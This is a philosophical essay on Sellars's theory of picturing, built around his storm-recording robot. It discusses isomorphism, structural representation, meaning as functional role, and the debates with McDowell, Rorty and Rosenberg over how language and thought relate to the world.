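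The same is true of isomorphism. If f is an isomorphism from the events to the marks, then its inverse is an isomorphism from the marks to the events. Pairing every mark with itself gives an isomorphism from the tape to itself. If two robots stand side by side in the same storm, their tapes will match each other better than either matches the weather. If picturing is defined only as isomorphism, then the storm pictures the tape, the tape pictures itself, and each robot's tape pictures the other tape better than it pictures the storm.

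The tape pictures the storm, and not the reverse, because the robot reads its tape in order to cope with the storm. Causal order can't explain the difference, since it varies across Sellars's own examples. Lightning causes the marks that record it, but the entry "I shall now turn down my microphone" comes before the movement and causes it. Sellars also describes the record as picturing the music which it can reproduce, and there too the picture comes first. The robot's use of its tape also explains why the tape doesn't picture another robot's tape. This robot's motors respond to its own tape and take it toward hills and away from ditches, but never toward the other tape as such.

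### Requiring the system to exploit the match

Since about 2000, several philosophers of cognitive science have worked out what it would take for a system to exploit a structural match, mostly without reference to Sellars. William Ramsey begins *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) by complaining that scientists call almost any inner state a representation if something outside regularly causes it. He asks what calling it a representation helps explain. A bumper that turns a toy car's wheels when it touches a wall is only a link in a causal chain. But if a car gets through a winding track because a pin inside it runs along a groove with the same bends, the shape of the groove stands in for the shape of the track, and we explain the car's success by citing the match.

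Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), adds a condition that bears on Newman's problem. The system's later processing must be sensitive to the relation among the inner items, and the relation in the world must matter to the task. His example is place cells, neurons in a rat's hippocampus that each fire when the rat is in a particular spot. The cells' positions in the brain have no useful relation to the layout of the maze. But cells for neighbouring spots tend to activate one another, and the rat's brain seems to use those connections to work out a route. So the relation that counts is the tendency to fire together. The robot's tape is a simpler case. Its scanner responds to the numerals but not to how dark the ink is, so "darker than" does not count.

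Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural Representations*, require the match itself to be a cause of success. They understand this in terms of intervention, so changing how well the inner structure matches the outer one should make the system do better or worse. An engineer could test this on the robot. If she erases the distance to the hill, the robot stops, but that shows only that it needs an entry there, not that the entry must be accurate. If she changes a correct 3 to a 4, the robot goes one kilometre too far, and if she changes it to a 5, it goes two. When errors on the road grow with errors on the tape, that is good evidence that the robot relies on the match.

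Such tests also help with the cable. Suppose the engineer sends false pulses down it on a day without thunder. The marks still match the pulses as well as ever, but the robot turns down its microphone unnecessarily. The robot's precautions depend on a match between the marks and the weather, so a match with the pulses is useful only to the extent that the pulses match the weather.

A fair objection is that exploiting a match is too easy, since even a thermostat does it. Its metal strip bends further as the room gets warmer, so the strip's positions match the order of temperatures, and the thermostat uses this match. Defenders can reply that a thermostat responds to one temperature at a time and never uses the relation between two positions of the strip to find out about a third. The robot does something like this with relations between times when it subtracts one time from another and predicts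 thunder. The difference between the robot and the thermostat is probably one of degree, and Sellars did not need to deny that.

### How a picture can be wrong

If picturing is isomorphism, it is hard to see how a map can put a town in the wrong place and still be a map of that country. Suppose the robot prints the times of the lightning and the thunder the wrong way round. The entries no longer match the storm under the intended pairing, but they do under another. If any match will do, the robot has made an accurate picture by a different projection, so no tape could ever be wrong.

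The remedy is to fix the pairing before checking the match. The method of projection pairs a kind of mark with thunder and particular numerals with a particular time. The relations among the marks may still not agree with the relations among the events. An entry can be false even when there is no event corresponding to it. "Lightning at the hill, 14:50:00" specifies a place and a time, and the entry is false if there was no lightning there then.

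This works only if the method of projection is settled, and the wiring may not settle it. Suppose the robot's sensors are worse than Sellars imagined, so that one "lightning" entry in ten follows the beam of a lighthouse. We would like to say that the robot is wrong one time in ten, but someone could equally say that the mark corresponds to lightning-or-lighthouse-beams and that the robot is never wrong. The numeral 6 raises a similar difficulty. Suppose the radar prints 6 for a hill three kilometres away, and the motors respond to a 6 by driving six kilometres. The radar and the motors treat 6 as different distances, and Sellars's phrase "added to, scanned, and responded to" covers both without identifying which is at fault.

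His principle about uniformities helps a little. Klemick infers from it that a referring expression either generally succeeds in picturing its object or has no meaning. That allows for occasional mistakes but not wholesale ones, though we can't use it to determine whether the lighthouse cases are mistakes.

Richard Rorty raised a different worry, that we might be unable to find out when a picture is wrong. He wrote that the gods may be amused to see us "predicting better and better while picturing worse and worse". The philosopher Luz Christopher Seiberth replies that Sellars meant picturing to explain how language can be about the world, not to give us a way to check beliefs. Klemick thinks this misses the point, because Sellars made correct picturing the standard of correct assertion. If we cannot tell whether we picture correctly, we cannot tell whether our basic assertions are correct.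 He suggests that Sellars's best answer to the sceptic is purely pragmatic.

Rorty's example of the laughing gods has less force if exploitation helps to fix what a picture is of, because success and accuracy are then connected from the start. But a robot can still succeed with an inaccurate picture. If it represents the hill at twice its real distance, and sound as travelling at twice its real speed, it will predict to the second when the thunder arrives. It will discover the mistake when it drives to the hill. The more different things a robot does with one map, the fewer errors can cancel out in all of them.

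### Does "use" bring purpose back?

Sellars's 1960 text already contains the core of the best replies. His phrase "added to" describes the causal connection, and "scanned, and responded to" describes sensitivity to some relations among the marks and not others. Together they answer Newman's objection, and the one-way direction of scanning answers Goodman's. Sellars did not require that the match explain success, although his remark about the robot's "ever more adequate adjustment to its environment" comes close.

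The distinction matters because sensitivity and success are different kinds of fact. An engineer can establish that the scanner responds to numerals but not to ink without knowing what the robot is for. But she must know what the robot was supposed to do before she can say that it succeeded in reaching the hill, or that it turned down its microphone needlessly. The choice between the weather and the cable depended on success, as does the verdict on the lighthouse.

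Sellars's later descriptions suggest the same. In *Naturalism and Ontology* he says that something is a map because of its place in "practical reasoning concerning getting around in an environment". Koons and Sachs say that the robot pictures in order to explore and the missile pictures in order to destroy its target. In *Science and Metaphysics* Sellars allows that a sophisticated robot could produce pictures mechanically, but adds that when we think of pictures as correct or incorrect, we think of the regularities behind them as subject to "rules of criticism". This is compatible with his claim that correct assertion depends on correct picturing. Whether the marks match the storm under a given projection is a plain fact, but the idea that they ought to match it doesn't come from that fact.

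The account need not be circular, because purpose need not presuppose meaning. The cyberneticists thought that they could define a system's purpose as the state toward which feedback steers it, and this definition would fit well with Sachs's reading of picturing in terms of feedback. But a missile with a crossed wire steers steadily away from its target, and if its purpose is whatever its feedback brings about, it is working correctly. To call it faulty, we have to appeal to its designers or, in the case of an animal, to something like biological function. Ruth Millikan appeals to biological function, and O'Shea discusses her defence of picturing against Rorty and Brandom.

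Sellars can therefore say that the tape physically matches the world, in a way that is unlikely to arise by accident and doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the tape. He can also allow for mistaken pictures, but only if he says what the robot is supposed to do, and in 1960 the only available answer was that its engineers had decided this.

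## What is added by saying that a pattern means lightning?

On Sellars's view, someone who says that a mark on the robot's tape means lightning is classifying the mark, and uses the word "lightning" to name the class. On a common view of meaning, the statement instead reports a further connection between the mark and lightning itself, or between the mark and something abstract, such as the concept of lightning. Sellars thought there was no such connection to find. An engineer who accepts the common view may hesitate to say that a mark means lightning, even if she can trace every mark to a cause and check how well the marks match the storm, because she has seen no further connection in the wiring.

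### A German word and an English one

Sellars explained the idea with translations such as "'Mensch' means man". This sentence has the same grammar as "Hans owns a dog", so it seems to relate the German word to something, but it is hard to say what. The word doesn't mean any particular man, and if it meant all living men, its meaning would change whenever a man was born or died. It is even harder to say what the German words are related to in "'Drache' means dragon" and "'und' means and". Both sentences are true, even though there are no dragons and "and" doesn't stand for anything we could point to.

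Sellars gave the same account of all sentences that say what something means. If "Mensch" means man, then "Mensch" does the same job in German as "man" does in English. This is close to saying that the two words are synonyms, but a French reader who knows neither German nor English could learn from a French book that they are synonyms without knowing what either means. Someone who says "'Mensch' means man" assumes that hearers already use the word "man". To understand the sentence, hearers have to think of how they use "man" and expect German speakers to use "Mensch" the same way.

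Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as functional classification*, used a special notation for this. Ordinary quotation marks pick out a word by its spelling, whereas his dot quotes pick out words by their job. So ·man· is a common noun that covers every word, in any language, that does what "man" does in ours. The translation then becomes

"Mensch"s (in German) are ·man·s

and "means" turns out to be a specialised form of "are". Sellars compared this with chess. He imagined Texans playing the game with cars for pieces and counties for squares. Someone who calls one of the cars a pawn is classifying it by the moves that players may make with it, and nobody would look for a second object to which the word "pawn" connects the car.

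### What belongs to a role

A word's role consists of the same three kinds of move that Sellars built into his robot. For "lightning", these include saying the word on seeing a flash, inferring that thunder will follow, and getting out of the sea. Some words involve only some of these kinds of move. The role of "and" consists only of inferences, such as the one from "lightning and rain" to "rain", so Sellars could explain its meaning without finding an object for it.

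Sellars explained thoughts in the same way, as inner states with roles like those of sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he can claim the first explicit functionalist treatment of intentional states. A functionalist holds that what a state does makes it the state it is, whatever it is made of. On this view, we can't rule out meaning on the robot's tape just because the tape is not a brain.

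Not every step people take from a word can belong to its role. On hearing "lightning", one person thinks of thunder, another of Zeus, and a third remembers a holiday. If all these steps belonged to the word's role, hardly any two people would mean the same by it. Sellars can answer that the role includes only the steps that the rules of the language require or permit. But English has no rule book, and it is often unclear whether someone has broken a rule of the language or got a fact wrong, as when a person denies that lightning is electrical.

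### Why Sellars did not want a relation

As a nominalist, Sellars wanted an account of meaning without abstract objects, and his account does not need them. In a thesis on the development of Sellars's views, Cavaliere argues that Sellars's nominalism of 1948 to 1950 prepared the way for overcoming relational theories of meaning, which explain meaning as a relation between a word and something it stands for. If "dreieckig", the German for "triangular", has its meaning by standing for something, the obvious candidate is triangularity, and the philosopher then has to explain what triangularity is and how a mind grasps it.

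Sellars allowed people to say that "dreieckig" stands for triangularity, and he compared such talk with the sentence "The pawn cannot move backwards". That sentence is about pawns in general, not about an extra piece, the Pawn, that exists in addition to the wooden ones in the box. In the same way, he took talk about triangularity to be about ·triangular·s in general, that is, about words with a certain role. He thus replaced the nature that Thomists had placed in the intellect with a classification of words.

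The account also leaves room for mistakes, because it classifies a word by its role. A pawn is still a pawn when a beginner moves it backwards, and the move is illegal because the piece is a pawn. Similarly, "lightning" keeps its meaning when someone applies it to a firework, which is why the remark is a mistake. If "lightning" instead meant whatever regularly causes people to say it, a firework that regularly fooled them would count as lightning, which is the same problem as with the robot and the lighthouse beam. So anyone who states what a word means takes a position on how people ought to use it, which someone who only lists what causes people to say it does not do.

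### Translating one pattern

The same account applies to "::", the robot's mark for lightning. To say that "::" means lightning is to say that it is a ·lightning·, that is, that it does on the tape what "lightning" does in English. Sachs says that we can ascribe meaning to the robot's states to the extent that we can construct a translation manual for them. The translator has to notice what the robot responds to in their shared surroundings, sort its patterns by what they do inside the robot, and compare them with her own concepts.

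The term "translation manual" comes from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who imagined a linguist working out an unknown language by observing which stimuli prompt its speakers to agree to a sentence. Sachs points out that a translator of Sellars's kind takes internal processing into account rather than relying on pairs of stimulus and response. With the robot, she can open the case and see which patterns lead to which others.

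Suppose she studies the robot on the road south of the hill, after it has recorded three storms and before the afternoon when no thunder came. The table compares some uses of "lightning" with what she finds.

| Part of the role | What English speakers do with "lightning" | What the robot does with "::" | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Use it when they see a flash in the sky | Prints it when its sensors pick up a flash | Yes |
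| Perception | Do not use it for the beam of a lighthouse | Does not print it for the beam | Yes |
| Inference | Expect thunder all around, later at greater distances | Expects thunder only three kilometres south of the flash, nine seconds later | Partly |
| Inference | Conclude from thunder that there was lightning | Draws no conclusion, because its generalisation runs only from lightning to thunder | No |
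| Inference | Conclude that there was an electrical discharge | Has no mark for electricity | No |
| Inference | Work out what would have happened if lightning had struck the barn | Has no way of considering unreal cases | No |
| Action | Prepare for a loud noise | Turns down its microphone | Yes |
| Action | Get out of the water or away from tall trees | Has no resolution about either | No |

The translator cannot fill in this table for "::" alone. To find out that the robot expects thunder, she must already have translated its thunder mark, which she identifies partly by the way it follows "::". So she has to translate many marks together. Inferences alone are not enough for this, because two marks, one of which regularly leads to the other, could mean "lightning" and "thunder" or "struck match" and "flame". To tell which, she also needs to know what the robot's sensors respond to and what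 its motors do.

Roles also help explain why the translator shouldn't translate the thunder mark as "pulse", although the mark matches the pulses in the microphone cable at least as well as it matches the thunder. She uses "pulse" in reasoning about voltages and loose connections. The robot's mark leads to no entries about either, but it does lead to precautions against noise, as her word "thunder" does. Sachs compares the three-way process between translator, robot and surroundings to what the American philosopher Donald Davidson called triangulation. He thinks the purpose of ascribing meaning is to help the parties coordinate what they do. For example, an engineer who knows that "::" means lightning can read the tape as a storm warning and come down from the hill.

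### How close is close enough?

In the table, three of the eight comparisons are matches, one is a partial match and four are failures. A pattern such as "::" can be more or less like our word "lightning", but no single number, such as 40 per cent, measures how much, because the tally depends on how we divide the rows. If we split the last row into four precautions (leaving the water, moving away from trees, coming down from a ridge and unplugging the television), there would be seven failures and still three matches, although neither the robot nor English would have changed.

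The accuracy of translations between human languages is also a matter of degree. "'Éclair' means lightning" is only roughly right, because French speakers usually use "éclair" for the flash and "foudre" for the discharge that does damage, while English speakers use "lightning" for both. The robot records flashes but not damage, so its mark is closer in meaning to "éclair" than to "lightning", and a French engineer could translate it more accurately than an English one.

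People also tolerate large differences in belief when they translate. The narrator of *Moby-Dick* insists that a whale is a fish. A modern zoologist rejects this and many of the inferences that go with it, but she does not conclude that he means something else by "whale", because he applies the word to the same animals and expects them to spout, dive and sink boats. Sachs gives the example of someone who believes that geese are ducks. When we attribute this belief to him, we say how he is likely to deal with waterfowl and that his way of dealing with them conflicts with sound zoology. We could not accuse him of the mistake unless we had already translated his word as "geese".

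How similar the robot's mark must be to our word depends on why we want to translate it. An engineer who uses the tape as a storm warning can reasonably say that "::" means lightning. An investigator asking whether the robot understood that lightning endangers swimmers should say that it did not, and might prefer to translate the mark as "flash that comes before a bang". The two answers are compatible because they compare the mark with our word in different respects.

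There is also no obvious point at which meaning begins. A thermostat responds to cold and switches on the heating, so its state has something like the first and last parts of the role of "cold", but it makes no inferences. The robot comes closer to the full role because its marks lead to other marks. Some philosophers can reasonably insist that a state without any inferential role has no meaning at all. They will still need degrees of meaning above that minimum, since a child who has just learned the word "lightning" would also fail several rows of the table.

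### McDowell and the word "snow"

Sellars kept picturing, which relates mere marks to things, strictly apart from signifying, which relates meaningful words to other words. In a lecture published in 1998, the philosopher John McDowell argued that this leaves out something obvious. Consider the sentence

"snow" is true of snow.

This is a statement about a meaningful word, because the noise by itself is not true of anything. If speakers of another language used the same noise for soot, it would be true of soot in that language. But the statement also relates the word to the cold white stuff on the ground, not to another word. McDowell concluded that Sellars had overlooked relations between language and the world that we can describe while treating the language as meaningful.

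McDowell drew on the logician Alfred Tarski, who showed how to define truth for a whole formal language by starting from what its individual expressions apply to. Davidson later turned such definitions into theories of meaning for languages that people speak. In such a theory, a clause like "'Schnee' is true of a thing if and only if it is snow" helps determine when whole German sentences are true. The clause relates the word to snow, so it doesn't require any abstract entity that a nominalist would object to.

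McDowell also attributed the blind spot to Sellars's assumption that a relation between a word and a thing must be a plain matter of fact, like the relation between a footprint and a foot. Plain facts do not settle how anyone ought to speak. McDowell replied that whether a word is true of something determines whether it is correct to apply the word to it. Since "snow" is not true of ash, a person who applies it to ash has made a mistake. If McDowell is right, Sellars could have related words to the world and still left room for norms.

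This objection threatens Sellars's reason for describing the robot in two ways. He thought that talk of meaning only relates words to other words, so he needed a separate, scientific account to connect thought with the world. If we can already describe this connection when we say what words are true of, we don't need the scientific account to supply it. McDowell called the demand for such an account a demand for a "sideways-on" view, as if we could stand outside all our concepts and look across at how they meet the world. He thought this demand can come from scientistic prejudice, the assumption that a thing remains mysterious until natural science has described it, but in Sellars's case he traced it to the blind spot.

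### Can Sellars keep both the word and the snow?

Sachs replies that Sellars did not have to deny that intentionality relates minds to the world. Sachs thinks the trouble comes from expressions such as "means", "refers to" and "is about", which look grammatically like names of relations. Philosophers who take this grammar at face value end up positing meanings or propositions as the things related. Sellars could avoid this by leaving a future science of the mind to describe the relation in terms of feedback and other causes. Sachs adds that this science would replace only our everyday conception of how thought is directed at the world, and that people would keep the language in which they express their own and their community's intentions.

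This only partly answers McDowell. The warning about grammar is fair when someone says that "triangular" stands for triangularity, but "'snow' is true of snow" does not tempt anyone to posit an abstract object. Sachs's replacement relation also holds between snow and inner states that we describe without mentioning their meaning, whereas McDowell was talking about a meaningful word. Sachs thus shows that Sellars can have a relation between mind and world, but not that he can have the one McDowell accused him of missing.

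Lionel Shapiro (2011), in *Intentional Relations and the Sideways-On View*, argues that Sellars's thought does not suffer from the distortion that McDowell finds in it. If Shapiro is right, McDowell cannot help to remove the desire for a sideways-on view by correcting that distortion.

One can test this by trying to derive McDowell's sentence from materials that Sellars accepted. Sellars explained truth as correct assertibility, so that a sentence is true if the rules of the language make it correct to assert. It is natural to add that a general term is true of a thing if the rules make it correct to apply the term to that thing. The derivation then has three steps:

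1. "Schnee" means snow, so "Schnee" has the role of our word "snow".
2. Our word "snow" is true of a thing x if and only if x is snow.
3. So "Schnee" is true of x if and only if x is snow.

The conclusion relates a German word to snowdrifts. It treats the word as meaningful, and it concerns what is correct to say, because Sellars explains truth in terms of correctness. It does not mention triangularity or snowhood. The same steps show that "Drache" is true of x if and only if x is a dragon, even though there are no dragons. So Sellars can accept "'snow' is true of snow" without giving up his account of "means", and Shapiro's verdict on this point looks right.

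McDowell still has a point against some of what Sellars wrote. In *Science and Metaphysics*, Sellars denied that semantic statements assert relations between linguistic and non-linguistic things. Given the derivation above, he should have made the weaker claim that such statements do not report a natural tie between word and thing beyond whatever ties the word's role involves. We can take the derivation's second step only because we already use "snow" to talk about snow, so the derivation extends this ability to the German word without explaining where we got it.

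McDowell thinks no explanation from outside is needed here, while Sellars wanted one. Valencia (2025), in a thesis on the dispute, describes Sellars as trying to preserve the irreducibility of norms while ultimately grounding them in the causal world that science describes. Whether this is prejudice depends on which question the scientific account answers. If someone tells the engineer that "::" is true of lightning, she learns when the robot would be wrong to print the mark, but not why it prints the mark during storms and leaves it out on clear nights. It would be strange to call this ordinary question about a machine scientistic.

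McDowell could accept all this and reply that the engineer's answer would explain the printing but not the meaning. To answer him, Sellars has to show that the printing and the meaning are connected, and his account of role begins to do this. The role of "lightning" includes responses to flashes, so a pattern that the robot printed regardless of the weather would not have that role, however good the robot's inferences were.

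## Does the match with the world come first, or the meaning?

If the robot printed "::" regardless of the weather, the mark could not mean lightning. So the meaning of the mark depends in some way on its connection with flashes. It is tempting to add that the connection also depends on the meaning, because ink and flashes seem to have nothing to do with each other until someone takes the ink as a record of the flashes. Three claims are easy to confuse here:

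1. The picturing requirement: nothing has a meaning unless it also pictures.
2. The interpretation requirement: nothing pictures anything until someone has interpreted its patterns as symbols.
3. The training claim: among speakers, the regularities that make up picturing exist because people follow norms of meaning.

The two requirements can't both hold in every case. Suppose the tape pictures the storm only because an engineer interprets it. To interpret it, she must have thoughts about storms, and those thoughts must picture storms under the picturing requirement. But under the interpretation requirement, they can do so only if someone interprets them, and that person's thoughts need an interpreter too, and so on without end. She can't stop this regress by interpreting her own thoughts, because her interpretation would need a meaning before it could give them one.

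"Depends on" is also ambiguous. A doctor's knowledge of the measles depends on the spots, but the existence of the spots depends on the measles. Sachs (2018), in *‘We pragmatists mourn Sellars as a Lost Leader’*, discusses a version of this distinction in the American pragmatist C. I. Lewis, whose *Mind and the World Order* Sellars studied in a seminar. Lewis separated what a thing is (its *ratio essendi*) from how we know it (its *ratio cognoscendi*). He thought that philosophers should study only how we know things and leave the rest to science, whereas Sellars wanted an account of the mind that covered both.

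Something can also be necessary for a thing to exist without explaining it. A barn can't burn without oxygen, but oxygen doesn't explain why this barn burned on Tuesday. Similarly, meaning might be impossible without picturing even if picturing doesn't explain what any particular word means.

### What Sellars wrote

The clearest evidence is a sentence from Sellars's 1960 lecture, quoted by Koons and Sachs. Sellars wrote that an isomorphism "in the real order" between the developed intellect and the world is "a necessary condition of the intellect's intentionality as signifying the real order", and that we must sharply distinguish the isomorphism from the intentionality. McDowell finds the picturing requirement in this sentence, and he is right that Sellars made meaning depend on the match. The dependence is one of existence, since Sellars was talking about what an intellect must have in order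 to signify anything real.

The same sentence is evidence against the interpretation requirement. If a match existed only once someone interpreted the marks, Sellars could not have placed it in the real order, where marks are considered without their meaning.

It is less clear that all meaning requires picturing. Sellars wrote about a whole intellect and about signifying the real order, not about each word, and it is hard to see what "and" would picture. Koons and Sachs set two conditions: a thinker's inner states must vary systematically with the surroundings, and they must take part in inferences. The inferences give the states content, and the variation makes that content empirical, or about the world of experience. On this view, a machine that did only arithmetic could have states with content, though the content would not be empirical. Sellars's sentence supports the claim that empirical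 content requires picturing better than the claim that all meaning does.

Sellars's remarks about the tape fit the same interpretation. He wrote that it is a map "only by virtue of the physical habitus of the robot". *Habitus* is the scholastic word for a settled disposition, familiar to his Thomist audience, and Sellars then explained it as the robot's mechanical and electronic propensities. That explanation doesn't involve anyone reading the tape. At the end of the lecture he identified the intellect, as part of the real order, with the central nervous system. He hoped cybernetics would help explain how the nervous system pictures, a hope that would be odd if its patterns pictured nothing until someone interpreted them.

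Translation depends on the match in a similar way. A translator of the kind Sachs describes starts from what the robot's marks respond to and what they lead to. If those connections didn't exist until she finished her translation manual, she would have had nothing to base it on.

Some of Sellars's later remarks suggest instead that meaning comes first. In *Naturalism and Ontology* he observed that maps have no words for actions such as going forward or turning right. A map may show that Chicago is north-east of Urbana, but a traveller can infer "I should go north-east" only after translating the map into a language that has such words. He concluded that "the point of being a map is to translate into sentences" that connect with practical talk about getting from one place to another. This fits his claim that something is a map because of its place in practical reasoning. If every picture is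 a map in this sense, every picture needs a user who has concepts.

These remarks fit a road map, which is useless without a reader. The robot's tape doesn't need a reader, because the robot's wiring moves it according to the tape's entries about where things are. One could call this wiring a kind of practical reasoning, but "reasoning" would then need the same quotation marks as the robot's "inferences". So the later remarks, like the lecture, make use essential to a map, but they don't show that someone must interpret a tape before it can match the world.

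### If nobody ever read the tape

Trees in Arizona grew wide rings in wet years and narrow ones in dry years for centuries before the astronomer A. E. Douglass began to study them in the early 1900s. Douglass discovered a match between rings and rainfall that already existed. The match between the robot's tape and the storms is just as independent of human readers. If everyone left the robot alone on its road, it would still stamp "::" after a flash, and the numerals in the entry would still correspond to the time.

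The result is different if the robot's scanner fails but its printer keeps working. The entries on the tape still line up with the storms, so the isomorphism remains, but nothing in the robot responds to the entries. Sellars included scanning and response in the method of projection, so on his account the tape is no longer a map but something like a tree trunk. Picturing therefore requires a reader of a sort, but that reader can be a scanner that reacts to the shapes of marks without taking them as symbols, as a lock reacts to the shape of a key.

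The robot's engineers had to think about lightning to design a lightning detector, so the match does depend on meaning for its origin. Their thoughts explain how the wiring came about, but once the wiring is in place, it produces the match without them. Similarly, a bridge exists because an engineer understood what "load" means, but whether it holds up a lorry does not depend on what anyone understands.

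The designers matter more when the robot makes a mistake, because an entry is judged by what they intended, and their intentions are certainly about something. The *correctness* of the robot's pictures therefore depends on meaningful thoughts in a way that the match itself does not.

### Finding the match without a dictionary

An engineer who has never seen the robot's code could find much of the match from records alone. In a made-up example, she photographs the tape for a month while her own instruments log flashes, sounds, passing vehicles and temperature. The instruments log 50 flashes, and the mark "::" appears within a second after 46 of them, or 92 per cent. The mark appears 49 times in all, so 94 per cent of its appearances follow a flash. Nothing else in her log matches the mark nearly as well. She also notices a group of numerals that goes up by one with every second on her own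 clock.

Next she interferes with the robot. When she covers the sensor, flashes no longer produce the mark. When she feeds in an entry with "::" and the right numerals on a quiet afternoon, the robot turns down its microphone. She has now learned a lot about what the mark responds to and what it does, without deciding whether it is a word or what it means.

In practice she would probably guess at the meaning first. Someone has to choose what the instruments log, and if she had left out flashes, she could have studied the tape for years without finding the pattern. Guessing that the robot keeps a weather diary would save her a lot of time and help her concentrate on the weather and ignore the pulses in the microphone cable. But the guess only helps her find the match, which was there before she guessed and would have been there if she had guessed something else.

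The interpretation requirement is therefore false of the robot if it means that the match can't exist unless someone interprets the robot's patterns as symbols. It is partly true of how people discover a match, since they often start by treating patterns as symbols, but another engineer with enough instruments and patience could find the match without doing so.

### How norms produce a match among speakers

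Speakers have no engineer, and according to the training claim, training by other people takes the engineer's place. Koons and Sachs give the example of a rule that people should say "red" only in response to red objects. Parents and teachers encourage a child who calls a tomato red and correct one who calls it blue. After enough of this, the child's use of "red" varies regularly with the colour of things.

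The child doesn't need to understand the rule. Sellars distinguished rules about what someone ought to do from rules about how things ought to be. It ought to be the case that clock chimes strike on the quarter hour, but the chimes don't obey this rule. The people who look after the clock are responsible for making it true. Likewise, it ought to be the case that children say "red" in the presence of red things, and adults make sure they do.

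So norms cause the regularity, but the regularity is still an ordinary fact. Sellars used this point in *Naturalism and Ontology* to answer an objection to his whole theory. The objection was that saying a set of sentences *correctly* pictures some objects uses normative language, so picturing seems to be a form of truth and not a relation in nature. Sellars agreed that "correct" is normative, but replied that picturing itself consists only of the factual uniformities that go with the principles people accept.

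The reply shows that a factual regularity exists alongside the norm, but not yet that an observer could pick out the right regularity without knowing the norm. Suppose that speakers sometimes call orange things red at dusk. Their behaviour fits both the pattern "say 'red' of red things, with occasional lapses" and the pattern "say 'red' of red things, and of some orange things at dusk". If other speakers correct the remarks made at dusk and the people who made them take them back, the remarks were probably lapses. An observer has less evidence of this kind about the robot, since no other robot objects when it stamps "::" for the beam of a lighthouse.

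In McDowell's account of Sellars, norms of meaning and picturing seem to depend on each other in a circle. Words can be subject to these norms only if speakers' use of them stands in regular factual relations to things, and those relations exist among speakers because the norms are in force. This is no difficulty for any particular child, whose speech is shaped by the norms of adults who already picture the world. The first speakers are harder to account for, since nobody had trained them. Sellars can reply that they were already animals who found their way around with inner maps. If so, human beings could picture the world before they had any norms, and a community could have built up norms gradually from habits that already matched their surroundings.

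Sachs reports Churchland's argument that infants develop their understanding in a perfectly rational way before they have any language, and that adult intellectual development is not different in kind. If Churchland is right, the training claim covers only part of the picturing that humans do. The claim doesn't apply to the robot, because the robot's regularities come from its wiring.

### Rorty against Rosenberg

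Richard Rorty made the most famous complaint about picturing, that it serves no purpose. He had been a committed follower of Sellars for the first twenty years of his career. In 1979 he criticised Jay Rosenberg, who had defended Sellars's theory in *Linguistic Representation* (1974), and distanced himself from Sellars too. "So we pragmatists mourn Sellars as a lost leader," he wrote, a line Sachs takes for his title. The phrase "lost leader" comes from Robert Browning's poem accusing Wordsworth of deserting the liberal cause.

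Rorty based his complaint on Sellars's attack on what Sellars called the Myth of the Given, the idea that the senses can supply knowledge that depends on no concepts or other knowledge. Rorty took the myth to be a confusion between what causes a belief and what justifies it. A flash may cause a sailor to believe that there is lightning over the harbour, but if someone challenges her, she has to defend the belief with other beliefs, such as that her eyesight is good and that nobody is letting off fireworks. Rorty thought that once we distinguish causes from justifications, we have no reason to look for a further connection between inquiry and the world. He wrote that the search for one "needs elimination rather than naturalization".

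Rosenberg had already conceded much of this. He argued that, as languages develop, the structure of speakers' noises and marks tends to match the structure of the world more closely. But he denied that anyone could choose between two theories by checking which one matches better, because we can only look at the world through some theory. We learn of the match indirectly, when our theories explain more and more of what we experience. In a 2007 book, he gave the example of the sentence "a is red". Once it belongs to our language, "its picturing, so to speak, takes care of itself". To find out whether the sentence is a correct picture, we only have to find out whether a is red.

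This is also Rorty's objection. If we check whether a tomato is red by looking at the tomato, the theory of picturing has not helped us check anything. Rosenberg has to answer that the theory was meant to explain why a practice of checking and revising makes progress over generations, not to help with the checking itself.

Sellars himself expected picturing to play this role. Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, explained truth in terms of what the scientific community would accept in the long run. Sellars admired the idea but thought Peirce had left this acceptance without an intelligible foundation. In the preface to *Science and Metaphysics*, which Sachs quotes, Sellars suggested that his chapter on picturing supplied what was missing. A Rorty-style pragmatist can answer that agreement among inquirers needs no foundation. But it is reasonable to ask why inquirers who never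 meet and start with different opinions should arrive at the same figure for the speed of sound.

### Friction and feedback

Sachs defends picturing by arguing that thought needs friction, meaning resistance from something we cannot change by changing our minds. He quotes Sellars's remark that when we change our concepts we do not thereby "change that to which we are responding". For example, lightning would still burn down a community's barns if the community began to classify it differently.

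The robot's own rules partly constrain what it prints, since it can't consistently keep both "thunder at the road, 14:30:09" and "peace at the road, 14:30:09". One might therefore look for friction in reasoning itself. Sachs replies that incompatibility establishes at most what is possible, not what is actual. The rules require the robot to drop one of the two entries, but something outside the system of entries has to determine whether there was thunder.

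Rorty never denied that the world affects us, so he could accept all of this and still ask why we should speak of picturing and not simply of causes. Koons and Sachs have the better answer. They imagine that Isabella, the driver whose map put Chicago south of Urbana, also believes that matches light after being dipped in water. She dips a match and nothing happens. The water explains why the match stays unlit, but to explain why she *expected* a flame, and why she went to the tap, we have to mention the structure of her inner record, which pairs dipping with lighting where the world does not. This mismatch explains why she failed and, because she failed, she has a reason to revise her record.

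This defence needs a connection between a record of facts and action, but Sellars observed that maps contain no words for actions, which seems to rule that connection out. Koons and Sachs restore it with another example about Isabella. She is looking at a lake and some wild orchids when she notices an angry hippopotamus charging at her. "There is a hippopotamus charging at me" contains no instruction, but someone who wants to stay alive will go straight from it to running away. Koons and Sachs argue that such a step from fact to action can be good without a general principle in between. Sellars disagreed in the case of human ethics, and he gave his robot printed resolutions to connect facts to actions. On either account, a false entry in the record can lead to a failed action.

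Koons and Sachs go further, claiming that such failures consistently push inner maps toward greater accuracy. Their argument is weaker here, because feedback makes an accurate map more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Isabella could respond to the wet match by buying a lighter, or by deciding that only that brand of match fails in water. Either response would remove the difficulty without necessarily correcting the mistake in her map.

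### Do the defences go in a circle?

Koons and Sachs raise the worry about circularity themselves. Sellars held that a basic statement of fact is correct to assert if it is correct as a picture. But his account of correct picturing relies on rules about what speakers ought to say, such as the rule for "red". The two kinds of correctness therefore seem to depend on each other.

The circle disappears if we separate the rule for using a word from particular uses of it. The rule for "red" connects a kind of noise with a kind of object, but it does not determine what colour any particular tomato is. Similarly, a club can require its members to be over 1.8 metres tall without deciding how tall anyone is. Norms thus help to determine which match counts, but once speakers have the habit that a rule produces, whether a given use of a word fits an object depends on the object.

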